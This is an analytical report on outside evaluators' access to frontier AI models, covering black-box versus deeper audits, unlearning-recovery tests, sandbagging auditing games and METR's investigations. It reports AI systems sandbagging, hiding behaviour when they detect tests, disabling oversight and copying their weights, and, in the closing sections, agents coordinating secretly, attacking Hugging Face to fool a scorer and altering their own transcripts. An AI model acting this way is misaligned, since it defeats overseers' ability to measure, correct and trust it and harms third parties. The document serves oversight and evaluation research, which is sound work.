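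Nardo illustrates this with a forecast in which the best internal model speeds up software research 84-fold in February 2029. A model from three months earlier would speed it up only 9-fold, so outsiders who had to wait three months would work at about a ninth of the insiders' pace. Nardo expects this to overstate the gap, because outsiders often do work that AI speeds up less. The forecast is also highly uncertain.

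Nardo lists five possible causes of a gap, from most to least serious: companies never release their best models, they release them late, safeguards block outsiders' work, prices are too high, or outsiders can't fine-tune. In July, Nardo thought safeguards were unlikely to matter much, but several researchers disagreed in the comments. One said cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for their team's AI control work, and another said Fable blocked questions about pretraining even toy models. These are anecdotes, but they describe an existing problem, while the argument about release delays is mostly about the future.

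Security is the obvious objection to parity. One commenter replied that the added risk could be small if only a fifth as many outsiders as employees had access. With 1,000 employees and 200 outsiders, the number of people who could leak something would rise by 20%. This is a reasonable answer if the outsiders' security is as good as the company's, which may not be true of a small nonprofit.

Deciding who qualifies would also be hard. Nardo describes the outsiders, who include evaluators, academics, grantmakers, forecasters and groups working on brain uploads, as people trying to make the future go well. A company could not apply that test fairly. Evaluators who need a model to check a specific safety claim have a stronger and much narrower case for access.

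The same commenter pointed out that studying a model requires different access from using it. Someone who has the newest model but can't fine-tune it or see its activations could write code as quickly as an employee but could not run the probe experiment. Letting outsiders use the same models as employees would therefore leave much of the oversight problem unsolved.

### The developer as gatekeeper

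Under most of these arrangements, the company chooses who may check its claims. It can reject critics, approve friendly researchers, or grant too little access for a serious test. It may also judge the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* says the company decides "at our sole discretion" whether a reported vulnerability exists.

Shevlane anticipated this objection and gave two answers. The first is that publishing a model would not give the public power over it, because each user would be free to use it but would have no say over how others do. This is a good argument about misuse, but it is less convincing about oversight, because a researcher who wants to test a safety claim needs the freedom to use the model. The second, better answer is that governments or independent organisations could set the rules for access, including a minimum that developers must provide.

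Researchers have suggested several versions of an independent body. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends standard rules for granting structured access, which the US National AI Research Resource could write. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board, separate from the company's own research, that would weigh the benefits and risks of each proposal. They also consider using an outside organisation as an intermediary between developers and researchers. Shevlane imagines a central service that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could do what with them.

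Shevlane's version would help universities and small companies that can't afford to build a secure interface. It would suit frontier models poorly, because the service would hold copies of several companies' most valuable weights and become an obvious target for thieves. A body that approved applicants and experiments, but left the developer to run the experiments, would not need the weights.

Such a body could reduce favouritism, especially if it published its criteria and gave reasons for refusals. Bucknall and Trager warn that it could also break competition law, make it harder for new companies to enter the field, or concentrate power in the leading ones. Besides approving researchers, the body would need authority over which operations the interface offers, how long access lasts, and whether a security objection is good enough to refuse a test. Otherwise, the company could still control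 access by limiting an approved researcher to sending prompts and reading answers.

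## What deeper access lets an evaluator detect

A researcher limited to prompts and answers can still find serious problems. The case for giving evaluators more access depends on what they would otherwise miss. Its best-known statement is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, in which Casper and colleagues make an argument with four main premises:

1. A rigorous audit has to find rare and hidden failures, and give good reason to think that others are absent.
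2. Queries cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. They can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions.
3. Techniques that need deeper access, such as gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and the study of activations, find failures that queries miss, or find them with less effort.
4. Developers can provide this access at an acceptable risk, for example through an interface that keeps the weights on their own servers.

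They conclude that audits should come with deeper access when the public needs more scrutiny than queries allow.

The second premise is hard to dispute. The third is an empirical claim, and in 2024 some of the best evidence for it came from image models. An attacker with gradients can change every pixel of an image slightly in the most damaging direction, but text consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive. They also noted that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. An auditor could do the same without access to the closed model's internals.

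Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm auditing company, rejects much of this argument in *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024). She thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave the reasons to engineers. She also says she does not need to guess at relevant inputs, because she uses all the historical records she can get of how a system treated real people. Her approach suits a hiring tool that has made thousands of decisions. But an unreleased frontier model has no such records, and collecting them for a failure that could kill people would mean letting the failure happen first.

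### A failure that occurs once in 100,000 attempts

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 attempts at a certain kind of task. An evaluator runs the task 10,000 times. The chance that every run looks fine is:

(1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

The evaluator therefore misses the behaviour about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, she needs *n* runs, where:

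*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999 ≈ 299,600

That is about 300,000 runs. At $1 each, which would be cheap for a long task with software tools, they would cost $300,000. If customers later gave the model 10 million such tasks a day, it would do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. If the behaviour appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and no test prompt contains it, more runs of those prompts won't reveal it.

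### What log-probabilities add

An evaluator with log-probabilities can sometimes replace those 300,000 runs with one. The probability that a model gives a particular answer is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token, given the tokens before it:

P(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ = exp(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

An evaluator can calculate the probability that a model will give a particular dangerous answer by running it once on the prompt followed by that answer. Suppose the answer has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying these gives 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. The interface has to return log-probabilities for the tokens the evaluator supplied, because the five most likely tokens at each step might not include them.

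This works only if the evaluator knows which answer to look for. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens. A model might have 1,000 ways to word the same dangerous advice, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. Their combined probability is 1 in 100,000, but an evaluator who checked only one wording would find a probability of 1 in 100 million and might stop worrying.

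Models that reason before answering add a further difficulty. The probability of an answer depends on the reasoning that precedes it, so the evaluator would have to average over many chains of thought. For an agent, the dangerous behaviour may be a long series of actions, interrupted by results from software tools.

Log-probabilities are more useful for routine measurement. On a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can read the probability the model assigns to the correct answer directly, instead of estimating it by asking the same question many times. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest that this could partly make up for a short evaluation, because fewer samples would give equally precise results.

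### Tests that alter the model

Access to a helpful-only model, which does not refuse requests, is not enough to detect dangerous knowledge if the developer has tried to remove it, a process called unlearning. The model may answer willingly but incorrectly while the knowledge remains in its weights.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They applied eight unlearning methods to it, saved eight versions from each, and added one version published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the lost knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the input, and six tampered with the model's activations or weights, in some cases through fine-tuning.

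The measure was a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could be used in weapons. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would give about 25%. The table shows the best version's results for each of four of the methods.

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After the most successful input attack | After the most successful tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
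| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked almost perfectly, but tampering recovered nearly everything that rerouting had suppressed. Only the last method held up reasonably well against tampering, and it impaired the model's fluency.

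The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied an input attack that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

These results describe a real danger for a model whose weights anyone can download, but they are harder to interpret for a closed model. A customer who can only send prompts could not have raised representation rerouting to 66%, since the best input attack reached 28%. Che and colleagues defend the stricter test as a safety margin, much as engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load. They also found that tampering results modestly improved predictions of a model's worst result under input attacks. With four predictors, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

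All 65 models came from one model with 8 billion weights, and knowing the answers to a biology test is not the same as being able to make a weapon. But the study is strong evidence for the third premise on one important question, whether an ability that seems to be gone is still there.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will look safer than it is. O'Neil says an auditor need not care about a system's reasoning as long as the system consistently passes. Her position is weakest here, because a model could pass consistently by detecting when it is being tested.

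*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, November 2025) reported evaluation-awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for the grading script during a test. Evaluators can count such cases only if they can read the raw chain of thought.

Evaluators who can also edit a model's reasoning can find out whether its awareness of being tested affects its behavior. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Apollo and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3. They measured how often the model took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is much better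 evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be. Some of the change might still come from the editing, which leaves the model with text it did not write.

A chain of thought shows only what the model writes down. Anthropic looked for unwritten awareness in Claude Mythos Preview by reading its activations with probes and a tool that describes activations in words. Awareness appeared in the written reasoning 0.8% of the time and in the activations alone 6.5% of the time. With a newer tool that translates activations into sentences, Anthropic found signs of unwritten awareness 16% of the time.

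These percentages come from different methods, so they don't establish a trend. Their accuracy is also unclear, because nobody has an independent record of what the model recognised. A probe might respond to something that merely tends to accompany tests, such as tidy formatting.

An evaluator can check a probe by changing the representations it detects and observing how the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. This supports the view that the representations affect behaviour. But changing activations can disturb a model in other ways, so an evaluator should also make equally large changes unrelated to testing and compare the results.

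In their joint article, Apollo Research and AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, recommend giving evaluators access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, models with fewer safeguards, and activations. They also ask any developer that has a method for suppressing evaluation awareness to let outside evaluators use it. Apollo would benefit from better access, but the last request is particularly reasonable because the developer has already built the tool and could offer it as a setting in its interface without revealing the activations behind it.

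Evaluators can do useful work with only some of a model's activations. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) matches evaluation techniques to levels of access and lists several that need information from only some of a model's layers.

### The sandbagging game

A model could also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password, and the other three did not sandbag. Some of the models also had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the second team, which had to identify the sandbaggers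 without knowing how the models had been trained.

In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes on the activations, but could not train the models. They judged one of the five correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the honest models was sandbagging, and the only model they recommended as fit to deploy, Cedar, was a sandbagger.

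In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Cedar improved sharply after training on a single correct answer, and the auditors raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also became less suspicious of one honest model. But they grew less sure about Oak, the sandbagger they had caught earlier, and finished by classifying two of the five models correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each.

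The auditors could read activations in the first phase, so it tested more than black-box access. Their probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, and the auditors would have guessed somewhat better if they had relied on the probes more. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors did not trust the results. Evaluators can gain little from access to activations until they have methods with known error rates.

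Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one correct example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Removal may be enough for a release decision, because an evaluator can use the higher score to judge the model's capability without knowing why the first score was low.

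The contest involved only five models and one team of auditors, so the scores are weak evidence of how often auditors would succeed in general. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that decide for themselves to sandbag.

### When black-box tools did better

The strongest evidence against the third premise comes from a larger experiment. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

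The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, and the next two reached 53.2% and 51.6%. All three were black-box tools that used a second AI model to write many varied inputs, and the agent read the responses.

Tools for reading or changing activations helped only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3%. When it was used, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads.

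Access to activations sometimes helped a lot. In one group of models, which opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation. It found it in 8 of 16 with a tool that picks out recognisable concepts in the activations, but in 15 of 16 with the best black-box tools.

Some of this may be due to the agent's limited skill. It often ignored a useful tool, or saw the relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. A human specialist, or a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than misbehaviour that develops on its own. Nobody knows which of their models most resembles a misaligned frontier system.

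"Black-box" access here also includes more than an ordinary customer may get. The best tool had the models continue plain text outside the usual chat format, which many commercial interfaces don't allow. A developer could give evaluators this kind of control without showing them any activations.

Simple tests have also found serious problems. Apollo Research reports that models, including o1 and Claude 3 Opus, disabled oversight mechanisms and tried to copy their own weights in test scenarios. It could observe these actions without reading any activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that black-box results show how the system would behave in practice. A fine-tuned copy is a different model from the one on sale. Evaluation awareness weakens this advantage, but it is still a good reason to begin with queries.

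The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper. Black-box access is insufficient for some questions, especially whether a model still has a suppressed ability and whether it behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. For finding an unknown unwanted behavior, more computing power and better prompts may be more useful than access to activations.

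Activations could eventually give evaluators better evidence than queries can that a model is incapable of a behavior. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tell conservative and liberal users what each wants to hear. Queries can only produce examples in which it does or doesn't. If no classifier could predict a user's politics from the activations, evaluators would have stronger reason to think the model could not pander in this way. But they could not try every classifier, and an untried one might succeed.

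Chains of thought have a similar weakness. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models' explanations of their answers tend not to match the reasoning that produced them. An evaluator can investigate an alarming chain of thought, but a reassuring one may just be incomplete. The sandbagging models in the contest had learned to underperform without needing to reason about it in writing.

### Earlier checkpoints and more time

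Testing earlier checkpoints might reveal a tendency that later disappears from view, but the case for doing so rests more on reasoning than on results. Apollo Research would look mainly for power-seeking and attempts to game the training process. It considers a rise and fall in ordinary misbehaviour, such as ignoring instructions, less likely to be a sign of scheming.

Apollo suggests building experience at low risk by finding two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and sharing only the training data used between them. A developer could also start with an old training run, whose secrets have lost much of their value. Evaluators could do this work while training continues, so it need not delay a release.

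The benefit of more time is clearer. In the sandbagging contest, the auditors ran out of time before they could train the honest model Yew, or train any model on the cybersecurity tasks where Oak was underperforming. Later analysis suggested that with this training they would probably have caught Oak and become less suspicious of Yew.

Deeper access also creates more work for evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that detailed information is less useful in a short evaluation because evaluators can't review it all. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast development and sharply rising computing costs were already straining evaluators that July. An evaluator given a few days to study activations may therefore learn less than one given three more weeks to query the model.

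### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues designed their three access levels partly to clarify what "appropriate" means in the EU's Code of Practice. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, raw chain of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, control over whether safety filters are on | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, control over how the software picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Adds full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, and full access to the filters |
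| Information | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, details of safeguards, brief statements about internal test results | Adds detailed descriptions of the company's test methods and the settings used to run the model | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and the design of agent scaffolding |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
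| When it might be suitable | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk | A significant jump in capabilities | A very large jump, especially if the decision to release depends on the results, or when privacy technology makes this access safe |

Although AL1 is described as "black-box", it would let an evaluator count written signs of evaluation awareness, compare checkpoints, and test abilities without refusals getting in the way. AL2 adds fine-tuning, which revealed hidden knowledge in Che and colleagues' experiments. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier companies because existing safeguards can deal with most of its risks. They describe AL3 as experimental.

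The treatment of activations is the weakest part of the scheme. The paper classifies a limited view of them as grey-box access but leaves them off its list for AL2, so an evaluator at that level could not look for evaluation awareness that the model doesn't express in writing. Hurel and colleagues include some activations in their version. Apollo Research wants activations provided by default whenever there is reasonable suspicion of sandbagging or evaluation awareness.

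If the access level depends on the size of the jump in capabilities, a model that hides its abilities may appear to be a minor update. An evaluator at AL1 would then lack the fine-tuning access most likely to reveal the mistake. Running a short fine-tuning test on every new frontier model before choosing the level would reduce this risk.

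## What outside evaluators have been given, and what they found

For several years, in most outside testing of frontier models, the developer gave evaluators an interface to a near-final version of the model shortly before release, and they sent it questions and tasks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues still described this as typical in 2026. That year, METR also began working inside developers' offices, where it could examine company systems as well as models.

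### Tests of near-final models

The best public record of the terms of outside testing comes from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI and grades developers on safety. In July 2025 it published companies' survey answers about who had tested their latest models, with what access and for how long. It published two later rounds in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. Most of the information comes from the companies themselves, through the survey or their system cards.

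| Model | Outside testers named | Deepest access reported | Longest continuous access |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | Helpful-only or base model without filters | More than 2 weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Nine, including METR, Apollo Research and both institutes | Helpful-only or base model without filters | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | None | Safety filters off | 3 to 5 weeks |
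| Grok 4 (xAI) | None | Helpful-only or base model without filters | More than 5 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | UK institute, Apollo Research | Pre-release version | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, both institutes | Helpful-only or base model without filters | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off | 2 to 3 weeks |
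| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | UK institute | Pre-release versions with full chain of thought | Not stated |

A base model has had only the first stage of training, so it has not learned to refuse requests. The July 2025 questionnaire also listed two deeper kinds of access: fine-tuning without safety restrictions, and direct access to activations or weights. The companies' answers for these models mention neither. An evaluator with only the access shown in this table could not have run the fine-tuning tests that Che and colleagues used to recover hidden knowledge.

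The testers of Grok 4 had the longest access, at five weeks, but xAI did not name them, so nobody else can ask them what they did or found. Zhipu's answers also call for caution. In July 2025 it ticked "yes" for outside testing, but explained that it intended to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name. A year later, it reported that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. Meta, by contrast, went from mentioning no outside tests for Llama 4 to naming eight organisations for its 2026 model, Muse Spark.

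The column on time gives the longest period any evaluator had, so others may have had much less. The UK institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, so it had at most a week before Anthropic released the model on 29 September. It still managed to vary parts of its test scenarios, which helps show what triggers a behaviour.

METR made a similar complaint about o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR had tested the models only with simple scaffolding and expected that more effort would produce higher scores. Rushed capability tests therefore tend to underestimate a model's capabilities, which is more dangerous than overestimating them.

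Outside testing can also finish too late to affect a company's internal use of a model. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders completed their tests of GPT-5 after broad internal deployment, and it gave much the same answer in 2026. If a model is dangerous to use inside the company, much of the exposure has already happened by the time a test ends just before public release. OpenAI deserves some credit for being the only company in the 2026 round to disclose how outside testing related to internal use.

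### Publication terms and results

OpenAI let evaluators publish without approval if they ran their tests independently on the released model. Results from before release fell under a confidentiality agreement, and evaluators needed OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system cards, and it showed evaluators its summaries of their work before publishing them. Anthropic let evaluators publish after a review in which it could redact material, and published its own summary of their main findings.

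For Gemini 2.5 Pro, outside evaluators chose their own methods and gave Google their analyses and raw data. Google staff then rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. The public could not tell whether the evaluators agreed with the ratings.

Payment is another possible source of bias. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says payment never depends on the results. METR and the two government institutes have no financial ties to OpenAI, though it provides free use of its models for testing. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that payment by developers limited evaluators' independence. It probably does somewhat, because an evaluator that needs the next contract has a reason to avoid conflict with the developer. But a ban on payment would leave the work to governments and to organisations with rich donors.

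The published results are often reassuring but narrow. Apollo Research tested an early version of GPT-5.5 for scheming and found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophe than from the older models it used for comparison. This is little evidence of whether those older models were safe. The UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated attack on a company's network. It estimated that the model completed work that would take a person about five hours, out of more than ten for the whole course. This kind of result is more useful because readers can compare the next model with it.

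None of these tests checks the developer's own evaluations. The institute looked separately for reviews in which outside experts had verified a company's internal tests of dangerous capabilities and its interpretation of the results. In July 2026 it found no mention of such a review for any of the nine companies' flagship models.

### GPT-5 and the answers OpenAI attested to

METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 partly filled this gap. METR considered three ways the model might cause a catastrophe: by greatly speeding up AI research, by copying itself and surviving without human help, and by sabotaging its developer's work. It tested the model on its usual software tasks and read the model's reasoning. It estimated that GPT-5 could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. All three dangers seemed to require much greater ability.

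A low score supports this conclusion only if the test measured the model fairly. METR therefore asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that no change in the model's design had made its reasoning much harder to read than o3's. Another was that OpenAI knew of no internal results that contradicted METR's. A third was that OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would artificially lower its scores.

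With these answers, METR could conclude that GPT-5 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of the three ways, and that modest further development would not change this. Without them, it could have reported only how the model performed on METR's own tasks. The attestation let METR rely on what OpenAI knew without seeing the evidence, which makes it an easy and fairly safe form of disclosure.

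Its weakness is that METR could not check the answers, so a dishonest answer, or an honest mistake by an employee who did not know about a relevant experiment, would have carried over into the conclusion. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, so OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. The Future of Life Institute notes that METR published the full report.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

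METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a disaster through sabotage. The first, a 2025 pilot, covered Claude Opus 4, and a later one covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR could read material that Anthropic had removed from the public versions.

In both cases METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it did not accept every argument Anthropic made. For Opus 4.6, one of METR's concerns was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the evidence from the alignment tests.

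A review like this can expose a bad inference without any new testing, but the reviewer starts from the evidence the company chose to put in the report. If nobody at Anthropic ran a particular experiment, METR would have to notice that it was missing.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information, such as how they were using those models. Earlier tests had mostly involved models that were about to go on sale.

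METR concluded that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge. METR was describing what the agents could do and might be inclined to do, not reporting that this had happened. An evaluator can study ability and motive through an interface, but somebody would have had to search the companies' logs to find out whether agents had already started a rogue deployment.

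The report also became outdated quickly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its first risk assessment exercise to February and March 2026, about two months before the report came out. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

### Did companies act on the findings?

An evaluation can be accurate and still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, tried to measure how often companies respond. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, then narrowed them down:

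- 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks.
- 179 of those also met the study's criteria for a significant risk.
- For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public.

The study counted a company's response only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Only 25 findings led to such a response. The study found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

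Companies may have fixed some of the 86% of serious findings (154 of 179) that got no documented response, because the study puts quiet fixes and fixes that don't credit the evaluator in that group. If companies had dealt with half of the 154, the true response rate would be about 57% (102 of 179). The study also relies on published reports, so it may be missing flaws that evaluators found under confidentiality agreements and companies repaired before release.

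The study's main complaint is fair, even though Casper has long argued for stronger outside access and the study defines a response strictly. A company that has fixed a problem loses little by announcing the fix, at least once the details are harmless, and outsiders cannot rely on a fix they don't know about. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, company responses, and later checks that fixes worked.

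### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning the evaluator worked inside the company with access much like an employee's.

In the test, one person examined part of the monitoring for a short time and found several weaknesses that nobody had known about. This is a strong result for so little work, and it suggests that more weaknesses remained. An evaluator with only an interface to Claude could not have produced this result, however long the access lasted, because the monitors are separate systems that no customer uses. The exercise was a pilot and does not show how well Anthropic's monitoring worked overall.

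### The Hugging Face incident

The next visit followed a serious failure in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into software. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible as set. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

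Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that agents had used a secret forum throughout May and June. Staff had noticed one earlier escape and cleaned up the affected system, but missed another two days later.

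The tests described earlier in this section would have been a poor way to catch this. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no evaluator would have received it for pre-release testing. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cybersecurity filters OpenAI had turned off for the exercise.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR went to OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, bringing the total to six. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

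The table shows what the three investigators could and could not see.

| Evidence | What they received | What this meant for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board | A small share of the communication took place elsewhere |
| Agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought | A little over 90% of the relevant activity; the agents had altered small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts |
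| The main model involved | No access; OpenAI said its own researchers had none either | They could not rerun the agents or try them in other situations |
| Data on OpenAI's infrastructure | Only what staff supplied on request | They could not search for evidence themselves |
| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | They could learn how OpenAI had put the data together |

The raw reasoning changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Before the investigation, The Decoder reported that their goal was to steal test solutions. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out the correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Cotra told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept coordinating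 after they had found the answers. A record of the break-in from Hugging Face's side could not have explained why they did so.

METR also found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task, and that some expressed ethical doubts, but this very rarely held them back. They did not try to alert a human. These findings about the models' tendencies come from text that OpenAI does not show to customers.

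The conclusions changed as the investigators received more data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Those transcripts could show how agents attacked, but not what share of them joined in, because the search was less likely to find agents that stayed out. For the final visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. METR could then estimate that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack soon after it began.

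The investigators also corrected a basic misunderstanding on that visit. A term that appeared throughout the messages was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. The investigators had mistaken it for a phase of one of the agents' projects.

METR checked the completeness of the data by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From the results, it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. It could not verify OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though it noticed no sign of redaction. METR was still in a much stronger position than with GPT-5, when it had only OpenAI's answers.

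### AI analysts and excluded questions

To read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to finish about 72 a day, or one every seven minutes in an eight-hour day. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and most arrived only for the last visit. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis.

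These agents made mistakes, and the investigators took some time to catch some of them. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another described a plainly malicious act by one of the attackers without making clear that it was malicious. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had deliberately misled it. It noticed no lying, but was not confident that it would have. METR also says it could not have completed an investigation of this size in the time available without AI help.

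The scope set a firmer limit. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. METR had earlier proposed that such investigations should also examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreed scope excluded all three, as well as the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

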